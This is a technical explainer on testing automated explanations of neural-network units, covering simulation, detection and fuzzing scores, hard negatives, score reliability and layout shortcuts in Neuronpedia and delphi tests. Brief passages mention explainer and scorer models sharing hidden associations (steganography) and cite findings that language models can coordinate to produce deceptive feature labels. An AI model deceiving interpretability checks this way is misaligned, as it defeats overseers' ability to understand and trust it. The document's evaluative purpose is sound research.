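# Testing automated explanations of AI model internals when the explainer's knowledge is unverified

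## How a language model is made to explain another model's internals

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of other neural networks respond to and do. Researchers took it up because networks have too many parts for people to inspect by hand. GPT-2, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. The model being studied is called the target model, and the model (or sometimes the person) that writes the description is called the explainer. A description may be as short as "words for family members". It can read well and still be wrong, so it needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

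### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes long lists of unlabeled numbers called activations. A neuron is one slot in one of these lists. It might hold 0 at the token "Wednesday" and 7.3 at the token "buffer". When the number is well above zero, researchers say the neuron fires, or is active, on that token.

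Many neurons respond to more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Under the usual hypothesis, called superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which works tolerably well as long as only a few concepts are present at once. The AI company Anthropic compares these combinations, called features, to words made of letters.

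A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover the features. It rewrites each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction belonging to feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing $\mathbf{x}$ accurately and penalises it for the total amount of feature activity, so most of the $f_i$ come out as zero. With so many features to spare and no such penalty, the network could simply copy its input, a point that *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) makes in its introduction to the method. The list of features is longer than the list of neurons. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they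 study most closely, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, work with SAEs of up to 262,000 features, fewer than 60 of them active at a time. The single thing under explanation, whether neuron or feature, is a unit.

One feature in Paulo and colleagues' collection comes from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model made by Google. It fires most strongly on texts that mention a buffer zone between Syria and Jordan, 25-foot buffer strips, and acids that the blood can buffer. Texts sampled from its whole range of activation strengths also mention Civil War buffs and Buffy kicking someone in the chin. An explainer given only the texts with the strongest activations described the idea of something that separates or protects. Given the wider sample, the same explainer wrote a clumsier description that covered zones and cushions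 as well as "buff" and "Buffy".

### What goes in and what comes out

The explainer in that example worked from marked texts. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) made this method prominent by having GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. Researchers run a large body of text through the target, record the unit's activation at every token, and pick out passages in which it fires. Paulo and colleagues give the explainer forty passages of 32 tokens each, with double angle brackets around the active tokens and their strengths listed underneath. A worked example in their prompt marks "over the moon" at strengths 5, 6 and 9, alongside other stock phrases, and gives a one-line sample answer about common idioms that convey positive sentiment. The explainer has no access to the target's weights, so it can only draw inferences about the target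 from the choice of passages and the marks on them.

Some versions also give the explainer a little information about the unit's output. In one record on Neuronpedia, a public website of units and their explanations, this information is a list of tokens that the unit makes more likely. The explainer's candidate explanation is that the unit concerns Welsh and Gaelic words, based on word fragments such as "wydd", promoted tokens such as "Gael" and passages on Welsh verse.

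A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation directly instead of example texts. Researchers run the target on some text, copy its activation at one token or at all of them, and insert the copy into the verbalizer's own computation as though it had arisen there. They also give the verbalizer a written prompt, which may be a specific question or a general request. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the name of the city?" A template reproduced in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) marks a place for the vector and asks for two or three snippets of text describing it. The verbalizer then produces an answer or a description in words. In the usual test, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) explains, the verbalizer gets the question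 and the activation but not the text that the target was processing. Some methods need no training when the verbalizer and target are copies of the same model. If the models differ, researchers have to train either the verbalizer or a mapping from one model's activations to the other's.

The explainer produces generalisations, such as "this feature fires on buffers", which anyone can check against thousands of further texts. When the verbalizer says "at this token the target represents a city in Norway", it is describing a single activation, and there is no obvious way to settle that claim by running more text through the target.

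Finally, an agent is a language model that can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give an agent twenty prompts from a task and one component of the target model, such as an attention head, which moves information between tokens. The agent's tools show where the head attends, translate intermediate activations into likely next words, and replace the component's output with its output on another prompt. In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments, often on prompts it writes itself. It finishes by returning a final description with a summary of the evidence. For comparison, Haklay and colleagues built a one-pass version, in which the same underlying model reads the results of experiments fixed in advance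 and answers once.

*SAGE* (2025) applies the same loop to SAE features and splits the work among several model roles: one drafts explanations, one writes test texts, one reads the resulting activations, and one accepts, rejects or refines the explanations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of teaching notes, describes MAIA, an agent of this type that investigates vision models by generating and editing images and checking which of them activate a unit.

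### Testing on other examples

Any forty passages have something in common. If the strongest "buffer" passages had all happened to come from town-planning documents, an explainer might have written "land-use regulations", and that explanation would have fit every passage it had read. The explanation would fail only on new text, where the feature fires on muscle chemistry but not on parking rules.

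Examples used to write an explanation cannot also be used to test it, which is the basic rule of the field, as in the rest of machine learning. The test needs held-out examples and a scorer, a model or person that gets the explanation and the held-out texts and predicts where the unit fires. A scorer that predicts a value for every token is called a simulator. *NeuronScope* (2026) defines a good explanation as the one that best predicts the neuron's activation on held-out data. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) follows a typical procedure, in which a model describes a neuron from the texts that activate it most and then, given only that description, sorts twenty held-out texts into ten on which the neuron fires and ten on which it does not.

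Testing an explanation on held-out examples does not help much if they all come from the same narrow range. The explanation about things that separate or protect would do well on any number of further texts in which the feature fires strongly, but it would miss Buffy every time.

The rule is harder to apply to agents, since they produce their own data. An agent revises its hypothesis until it fits the agent's experiments, so those experiments become training examples, even if they looked like severe tests when the agent designed them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) deals with this by reserving a separate evaluation set. Its agent does the reverse task, finding the feature that matches a given concept, but the same separation applies. The agent uses texts it wrote to search for the feature, and the result is evaluated on texts it has never had access to. For a trained verbalizer, the corresponding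 precaution is to test on activations and questions that were not in its training set.

Even with all of this, holding back texts does not keep the answer from an explainer whose training data included a published account of the unit.

### What the explainer is assumed to know

A language model's "knowledge" here means whatever it can reliably produce as a result of its training. Automated explanation constantly depends on the explainer's knowledge, which is usually unverified.

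The explainer needs to have the concept that the unit represents. Suppose a target model is trained on records of contract bridge and has a unit that fires on transfer bids, in which a player names one suit to promise another. An explainer without that concept reads passages full of "two diamonds" and "two hearts" and writes "bids in the red suits". This explanation fits what it noticed but wrongly covers every ordinary diamond bid. A scorer with the same gap makes the problem worse, because it could not use the correct explanation even if it had it. An agent may not do better, since it has to invent the revealing test text before it can learn from it; *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) acknowledges that models are generally weaker at this for abstract or context-dependent features. Human language might also lack the concept. OpenAI's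 *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that accompanied the paper by Bills and colleagues, lists among the method's limits that neurons could represent concepts "that humans don't understand or have words for".

A second worry is that the verbalizer may answer from its own knowledge instead of the target's. Suppose a firm moved its head office from Oslo to Bergen after the target's training data was collected but before the verbalizer's was. Researchers insert the target's activation at the firm's name into the verbalizer and ask where the head office is. The verbalizer recovers the name from the activation, fills in the rest from its own training and answers "Bergen". That is the correct city, but it isn't what the target learned. If the firm had never moved, the same steps could have produced "Oslo", which would look like a successful reading of the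 target's knowledge.

Li and colleagues illustrate the same ambiguity with a person called Alice, whose country of origin a verbalizer might read from the target's activations or supply from its own knowledge. They want a verbalizer to provide privileged information, meaning information about the target that can be obtained from its internal states but not from its input text or by prompting it. A knowledge mismatch, where one model has a fact that the other lacks, as with the head office, makes it possible to tell the two sources apart. A plainer failure is confabulation, in which the verbalizer makes a specific claim that is false and that nothing in the activation supports. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists the verbalizer's own tendencies as a language model among the possible causes.

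The last assumption is that the scorer takes the words as the explainer meant them, which is hard to ensure because English is often ambiguous. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ask whether the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes the question mark, and how much "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers. For example, a unit might fire only on words for mothers. The explainer spots the pattern and writes "family members, especially mothers", using "especially" to narrow the claim. The scorer reads the word as mere emphasis and predicts activity on "uncle" and "cousin". The explanation gets a poor score although the explainer had the right idea, and the score alone doesn't show that the wording was to blame.

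The opposite error, a bad explanation that scores well, is harder to catch. An explainer and a scorer with similar training might share associations that a human reader does not, so an odd or misleading phrase could still lead to correct predictions. Atkinson and Feucht mention this concern, calling it steganography (hidden writing). Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English. This would remove much of the ambiguity, but it would also make the explanations much less appealing.

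### Plausible, predictive and true

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds that it reasonably describes the unit's top texts. It is predictive if someone can use only the explanation to tell where the unit fires on new text. The explanation "land-use regulations" was plausible but not predictive. An explanation is true of the target's computation if it correctly identifies how the unit contributes to what the target does next.

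An explanation can predict a neuron's activations without identifying the neuron's function. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The explanation "fires on full stops" could predict its activations perfectly. But the neuron might be indicating that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences, and the explanation fits both. OpenAI concedes that explanations of this kind are "simply describing a correlation" and might do badly on text unlike the text they came from.

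Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a unit encodes from information that the model uses. Testing for use requires changing the unit's value and checking the effect on the output. For example, a tester can give the target model the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and save the value of a neuron that supposedly represents years. The tester then runs the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with the saved value in place of the neuron's own. If the target relies on that neuron for the year, it should now output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron has no detectable effect on this calculation, although it may still track years perfectly. Bricken and colleagues therefore ask for two interpretations of each feature, one of when it is active and one of its downstream effects, and require the two to be consistent.

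An explanation can also be true of the computation but of little help in predicting activations. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words related to reputation. That effect is simple to state, but the feature fires on passages where such a word is likely to come next. To recognise those passages, a scorer would have to do much of the target model's own work of predicting the next word.

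## Scoring explanations on text the explainer has not seen

### Explain, then simulate

The original held-out test, which OpenAI built for the neurons of GPT-2, uses GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI took 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data. For each neuron, it gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest single activations, listing each token with a number for the neuron's activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator, receiving the description and some unseen excerpts without the numbers. Atkinson and Feucht give different figures for the first two steps, 50,000 excerpts and the top twenty.

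The predictions run from 0 to 10. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the numerals, and Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain that the simulated value is the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by those probabilities. A simulator that gives 8 a probability of 70% and 6 a probability of 30% therefore predicts 7.4. The explanation's score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations $s_t$ and the actual activations $a_t$:

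$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

The sums run over every token $t$ in all the scoring excerpts combined, and $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are the averages. A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance.

Suppose the "buffer" feature has activations of 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2 on the five words "The blood can buffer acids". A simulator given the explanation "the word buffer" might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activations. If the explanation were "blood chemistry", it might predict 0, 10, 0, 10 and 10, and the correlation would fall to 0.53. Halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

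The result depends heavily on which excerpts the tester keeps for scoring. Atkinson and Feucht point out that neurons rarely fire on random text. The problem is worse for SAE features, which according to Paulo and colleagues are active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, a thousand random passages would probably not include one on which the feature fires, so there would be nothing to correlate. Researchers therefore combine the held-out excerpts that produce the strongest activations with a few random ones. Choi and colleagues use twenty top excerpts and five random ones for each neuron. The random excerpts penalise broad descriptions, since a simulator with a precise description should predict almost no activation on them. Paulo and colleagues accept that the mixture introduces bias, and describe it as a cheap way to reduce noise when each excerpt is expensive to score.

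The explanations of most GPT-2 neurons scored poorly on this test. Choi and colleagues give OpenAI's average score as 0.151. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, with explanations that scored at least 0.8, and reported that most of these neurons were not very interesting. OpenAI interprets a score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, which is a weaker claim than accounting for all of its behaviour. A low score is harder to interpret, because the neuron may have no simple function, the explainer may have missed it, or the simulator may have failed to apply a good explanation. Lee and colleagues think the first two both happen.

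### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so predicting it mostly means predicting whether it fires. Paulo and colleagues therefore ask the scorer yes-or-no questions instead of asking it for a number for every token.

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five short passages, and decides which of the passages activate the feature. Given an explanation about the tight end position in American football, it should accept a passage about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. Each passage has the same chance of being an activating one, whatever the others are, so the scorer can't find the answers by elimination. (Other shortcuts may remain, including explanation-free rules, which predict the right answers without reading the explanation.)

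In fuzzing, the tester marks some words in each passage, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Marks around "tight end" would be correct, but a mark around "about" in a sentence on offensive line coaches would be wrong. Fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores more closely than detection scores do, probably because simulation also depends on finding the right tokens. An explanation that names the right words but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

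The natural summary for yes-or-no answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{non-activating passages rejected}}{\text{all non-activating passages}}\right)$$

Accuracy would be misleading on ordinary text. If a feature fires in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, a scorer that predicted it never fires would be right more than 99.99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5. Paulo and colleagues test each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal.

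These tests also use far fewer tokens than simulation. For 100 passages, detection takes about 17,000 input tokens and fuzzing about 20,000, compared with 105,000 for the more efficient form of simulation. That form also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the best closed models do not release. The lower token use lets Paulo and colleagues test more of the feature's range, with ten activating passages from each tenth of the distribution of activation strengths. As with the "buffer" feature, explanations written only from the strongest examples are worse at identifying weaker activations but better at ruling out non-activating text.

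The choice of scorer also affects the score. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower detection and fuzzing scores. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced similar score distributions on those two tests for the same explanations, but Claude gave higher simulation scores on average. A paper that changes its scorer can therefore report progress even if its explanations are no better.

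### How "medical text" can score 0.99

Suppose a unit fires only on texts about the interaction between one blood thinner and one antibiotic. An explainer that has no knowledge of the interaction labels the unit "medical text", based on the patients, doses and drug names in the examples.

A tester runs detection with 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones. All the activating passages are medical, so the scorer accepts every one. If 2% of the random passages are medical, the scorer wrongly accepts two and rejects the other 98. The balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.98)/2, or 0.99.

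If the tester replaces the random passages with 100 medical passages on other subjects, the scorer accepts all 200 passages. The balanced accuracy drops to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is chance level. In general, if a share $m$ of the non-activating passages is medical, this explanation scores $1 - m/2$.

An explanation that named the interaction would score 1.00 on both sets if the scorer could apply it. On the random set, that is only 0.01 better than "medical text", a difference of two passages. With ten random negatives instead of a hundred, there would be an 82% chance ($0.98^{10}$) that none was medical, in which case both explanations would score 1.00. Simulation is somewhat stricter, because "medical text" doesn't specify which medical words matter. But five random excerpts usually wouldn't help expose the mistake, since there is a 90% chance that none is medical.

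A score of 0.99 is also a poor guide to how the explanation would perform in use. A unit that fires on one in 10,000 ordinary passages would fire on 100 in a million. Someone searching those million passages for "medical text" would retrieve the 100 along with about 20,000 others, so only about one result in 200 would be a passage on which the unit fires.

Holding out text catches explanations that fit the explainer's examples by accident, such as "land-use regulations" for the buffer feature. But "medical text" is true of every passage that activates the unit, so new activating text cannot refute it. The explainer's missing knowledge shows up only on medical text that does not activate the unit, and a random sample contains very little of that.

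EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, gives an example that requires no specialist knowledge. A feature fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and the explainer writes that it fires on "stop". This explanation has high recall, meaning it picks out most of the activating text. Its precision is low because it also picks out much text that does not activate the feature, such as mentions of a bus stop. Detection can measure both, but only if some of the non-activating passages contain "stop" in phrases like "bus stop".

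Hard negatives are non-activating texts chosen because they are easy to confuse with activating ones. Paulo and colleagues say that the selection of non-activating examples needs more work. Choi and colleagues reached a similar view when they tried to use their neuron descriptions. They found that descriptions are more useful for steering a model if they also predict which closely related contexts a unit is *not* relevant to.

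A tester can find hard negatives for the drug unit without knowing pharmacology or what the unit represents. The tester collects passages that the scorer accepts based on the explanation, runs them through the target, and keeps those that do not activate the unit. A related test, which Paulo and colleagues mention as earlier work by others, has a language model write new passages from the explanation and measures whether they activate the unit. Given the explanation "medical text", the model might write about broken wrists, vaccines and hay fever, and none of these passages would activate the drug unit.

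An explanation may still score poorly because of a fault in the unit. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a known fault of SAEs called feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to fire on arbitrary exceptions, where another feature fires instead. For example, a unit for drug interactions might not fire when grapefruit juice is involved. The explanation "drug interactions" would then score lower on passages about grapefruit juice, although it is probably the best short description available. A low precision score alone does not distinguish this lack of sensitivity in the unit from an explanation that is too broad.

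### Keeping the test separate

Holding back individual excerpts is the weakest way to separate the scoring text from the explainer's examples, because both can come from the same documents. Holding back whole documents is safer, but duplicates are common on the web, so a copy of a held-back document may still be among the examples. Scoring on a separate corpus, such as an encyclopedia instead of general web pages, tests whether the explanation holds for another kind of text.

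Researchers who train or tune the explainer or the scorer also need to hold back whole units. Otherwise their results may reflect adjustments to those particular units, even when each unit is tested on new text.

The work of Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, involves most of these problems. They set out to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model made by Meta, and divided their text into equal training, validation and test sets. For each neuron, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini read ten to twenty of the strongest training excerpts and wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A fine-tuned simulator scored these on the validation set, and the best one went into the database. (The procedure treats positive and negative activations separately, so each neuron has two descriptions.)

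Choosing among many candidate descriptions helps. For one neuron, five descriptions from an earlier stage of the project scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The low-scoring ones were about technical information or stability, while the best one was about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". An explainer with only one attempt would probably have missed the fragments.

Choi and colleagues report most of their scores on the validation set, which they also used to choose the winning descriptions. Some descriptions won partly because they happened to suit those 25 excerpts. If 25 equally good descriptions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 0.10 on average. Real candidates differ in quality, so chance has less influence on which one wins. When Choi and colleagues rescored the chosen descriptions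 of 100 random neurons on the test set, the scores differed from the validation scores by only 0.04 on average and were usually slightly lower.

That is reassuring about the database as a whole, but 0.04 could still matter when comparing two methods whose scores are a few hundredths apart. The bias also tends to grow with the number of candidates, so part of the improvement that Choi and colleagues report from sampling more descriptions may be luck. Choosing a description on one set of examples and reporting its score on another avoids this bias. They did this when they compared their descriptions with human ones, and the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 on the test set. Repeating it for every neuron would have taken 116 hours on a graphics processor, which they considered too much.

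The neurons used for training and scoring are separated less strictly. Choi and colleagues trained their simulator on the activations of about 4,100 neurons, using excerpts from the validation set, and their explainer on about 2,000 neurons. They compared explainers on neurons that had not been used to train the explainers. The database covers every neuron, including those used in training, but these make up only about 1% of the total and can't have much effect on the average.

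A bigger concern is that the simulator learned its task from descriptions written by much the same explainer. Choi and colleagues therefore rescored the automated descriptions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had no such training, and the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.38. They expected a drop because training improves simulation. They also warn that training can teach a simulator associations that make no sense to people, a form of the steganography problem. Testing on separate text would not reveal this, because the simulator would apply the same associations there.

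The choice of units can bias a comparison even if nobody has trained on them. Lee and colleagues compared OpenAI's explainer prompt with four simpler ones. They tested one group of neurons for which OpenAI's published explanations, written with its own prompt, had scored above 0.35. With GPT-4 as explainer, OpenAI's prompt came first on this group, scoring 0.228 against 0.225 for the runner-up. On randomly chosen neurons it came fourth of five, scoring 0.121 against 0.124 for the leader. Lee and colleagues recognised that they had selected the first group from neurons on which OpenAI's prompt had already succeeded.

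### How much the score depends on the set-up

A score should stay roughly the same if the tester repeats the procedure with different but equally reasonable choices. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one thing at a time, using four corpora, five random draws of activating examples, two explainer models and three paraphrases of the explanation. As a benchmark, they also compared three SAE architectures. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

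The measures were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is the extent to which the texts that activate a feature most strongly are also the ones in which the scorer finds the described concept. The detection score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer rates a random activating passage higher than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half. If the scorer can answer only yes or no, the AUC equals balanced accuracy.

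The choice of examples mattered far more than the choice of SAE. On Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while SAE architecture accounted for less than 7%. Each draw took ten passages at random from a feature's hundred strongest, so the largest source of variation was an arbitrary step that a researcher might perform only once. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%. For every measure on both models, the four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variance than architecture did.

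Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages are approximate because they did not test every combination of choices. Their statistical model, as printed, has no separate term for leftover noise, so the 59% may include a good deal of scatter in individual features' scores, as well as any effect that a draw has on all features together.

A second measure, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), addresses individual features directly:

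$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score across conditions. An ICC near 1 means the same features score well in every condition. An ICC near 0 means a feature's score in one condition barely predicts its score in another. Estimates from real data can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values under 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B.

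| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Scores were more consistent when the explainer changed than when the examples changed. Van der Ben and colleagues gave Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini the same ten passages for each feature. Detection scores were fairly consistent between the two explainers and simulation scores moderately so, but the fuzzing results were too uncertain to rule out a complete lack of consistency. Both explainers are small commercial models of comparable ability, so the comparison is only limited evidence about explainers with very different knowledge.

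Rewording an explanation had little effect on simulation or detection scores, which suggests that these scores depend on meaning. Fuzzing did poorly even on this test, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them, so the rewording might have changed the scores more with a different scorer.

On Pythia-160M, mean detection scores across the four corpora ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688. But for simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as two random selections would. Using these scores to pick individual features for closer study is therefore largely picking at random, even if the average is reliable.

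Part of the instability may come from small samples. Van der Ben and colleagues use ten activating and ten non-activating passages for detection. If a scorer is right 80% of the time on each kind, its balanced accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.09 from chance alone, compared with 0.03 for the hundred of each that Paulo and colleagues use. The ICC would also be low if the features were all about equally easy to explain, because there would be few stable differences between them. Larger samples might make the scores much more repeatable, but they would not make random negatives harder to classify.

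Two details in the appendix make the results less comparable with other work. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their scoring text as held out, but according to the appendix, both the explainer's examples and the activating passages for detection are the feature's ten strongest. If these are the same ten, the explainer has already seen every activating passage in the detection test. Their printed simulation prompt also calls for one number per text, although they describe the score as a token-by-token comparison.

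Low consistency between corpora is not always a fault. A feature for drug interactions should behave differently on medical journals than on computer code, where it may hardly fire or may respond to something else. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found low consistency between the Pile and C4, which are both largely general web text. The ten best features for simulation on one corpus overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict. Paulo and colleagues had reported that it made little difference whether the text came from the SAE's own training data. The two findings are compatible if Paulo and colleagues were looking at overall scores, since averages can hold steady while the rankings of individual features change.

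The corpus also determines which units get a score. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features in one large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens from one web collection. On a version of the Pile, which they regard as closer to the training data, only 1% never fired. The features that go unscored are the rare ones, and many of these may represent specialised concepts, which an explainer is most likely to lack.

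Van der Ben and colleagues state that they study whether scores are consistent (reliability), not whether the scores measure how well anyone has understood the feature (validity). Scores can be highly reliable without being valid. In the drug example, every explainer might write "medical text" and every draw might contain a couple of medical negatives. The score would then be 0.99 each time, even though the explanation is wrong.

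### When explainers agree

Another way to check an explanation is to ask several models to explain the same feature. Kim and colleagues adapt this from qualitative research, where several people interpret the same material independently and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Their system, DECODE, collects explanations from three language models and three kinds of score, and shows them next to the texts that activate the feature. A researcher decides whether the explanations fit the texts and, if they don't, whether the SAE or the explainers are the source of the problem. A classifier trained on a small number of these judgements then labels the remaining features. In a case study, three experts used the system on 16,384 SAE features.

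Disagreement between explainers usually helps the researcher decide which explanations to check. If one model writes "medical text" and another names the interaction, at least one explanation is incomplete. The value of agreement depends on how independent the explainers' mistakes are. If three explainers each miss a given concept 30% of the time, independently of one another, all three will miss it in only 2.7% of cases. But if they have similar training data and the same gaps, the figure could be close to 30%, and their unanimous answer would be hardly better than one model's.

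Kim and colleagues recognise that agreement may reflect shared biases, so they add the scores as a separate check. However, the scores also come from language models, and several models with the same gap in knowledge would score "medical text" highly on easy negatives. Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations of the same feature remained similar in wording and meaning across conditions, even when their scores varied widely, which also suggests that agreement is not a reliable shortcut.

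The human reviewer is a more independent check, and DECODE has two diagnostic categories for explanations that miss a shared context or a shared pattern in spelling or word form. But its intended users are interpretability experts, who would probably notice that a feature fires only on words ending in "-ology" and could easily miss an interaction between two drugs.

Using one model as both explainer and scorer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, removes even the limited independence that a second model provides. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop and cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels for features. A high score then shows that the model can apply its own description to new text, but not that the description contains everything a better-informed reader would have noticed.

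A more knowledgeable scorer solves only part of the problem. If the explanation is "medical text" and the negatives are also medical, even a pharmacologist would have to accept every passage, and the explanation would score 0.5. With the correct explanation, the pharmacologist would do well, but a scorer that could not recognise the interaction might do little better than chance. A tester who sees a low score on hard negatives can therefore try a better-informed scorer. If the score rises, the original scorer was at least part of the problem. If it stays low, the fault probably lies with the explanation or the unit. On random negatives, the tester would have no reason to try another scorer, because "medical text" would already have scored 0.99.

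## Scores that can be reached without a correct explanation

"Medical text" is a poor explanation of the drug unit, but it is about the right subject. A stricter check is to run the same test without the explanation. If the score barely changes, it is not evidence about the explanation.

Testers can run this control in several ways. They can shuffle the explanations, so that the scorer gets each unit with an explanation written for a different one. They can make an explanation slightly too broad or too narrow and check whether the score falls. They can also apply the same procedure to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for an explainer to find.

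### Clues in the layout of the test

A score can also be reached without a scorer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, looks for rules that ignore both the explanation and the text. These rules use only the way a test item was built: the positions of the tokens, the marks on them, and the sequence each token belongs to.

Neuronpedia stores results from fuzzing tests, in which a scorer judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate a feature. Chen took 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored runs, nearly all scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Without using the explanation, the rule "yes if the centre token is marked" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on these items, while the language models, which had the explanation and the text, averaged 0.838.

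The clue comes from how Neuronpedia's software crops each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. The software then marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, so the centre nearly always gets a mark. A non-activating passage has no peak, so the software places its marks using a random-number generator. But it resets the generator to the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same places, almost never on the centre.

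The number of marks is a second clue. In each non-activating passage, the software marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the software leaves unmarked in activating passages, so non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9. A rule that uses only the mark count scores 0.969.

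The centre rule's score of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen rebuilt from the software's code, because Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked. Chen also had to infer which version of the software was used. If the marks on non-activating passages are instead placed at random, about one in five of those passages has a marked centre by chance, and the centre rule's score falls to 0.880. It then beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The count rule's score is more reliable because it does not depend on where those marks fall.

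Changing the software can replace one clue with another. Newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. The count rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though on only 27 runs covering 12 features. The current version of delphi, the software released with Paulo and colleagues' method, no longer centres its passages by default. But it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating passage and in only 4.3% of activating ones, so the rule "yes if the 25th token is unmarked" scores 0.978.

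While copying delphi's sampling procedure, Chen also noticed that it uses the same seed to choose the explainer's examples and the test examples. For every feature, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples. Detection avoids the mark clues because its passages have no marks, but this doesn't help if the test passages aren't kept from the explainer.

### What a rule can score from the marks alone

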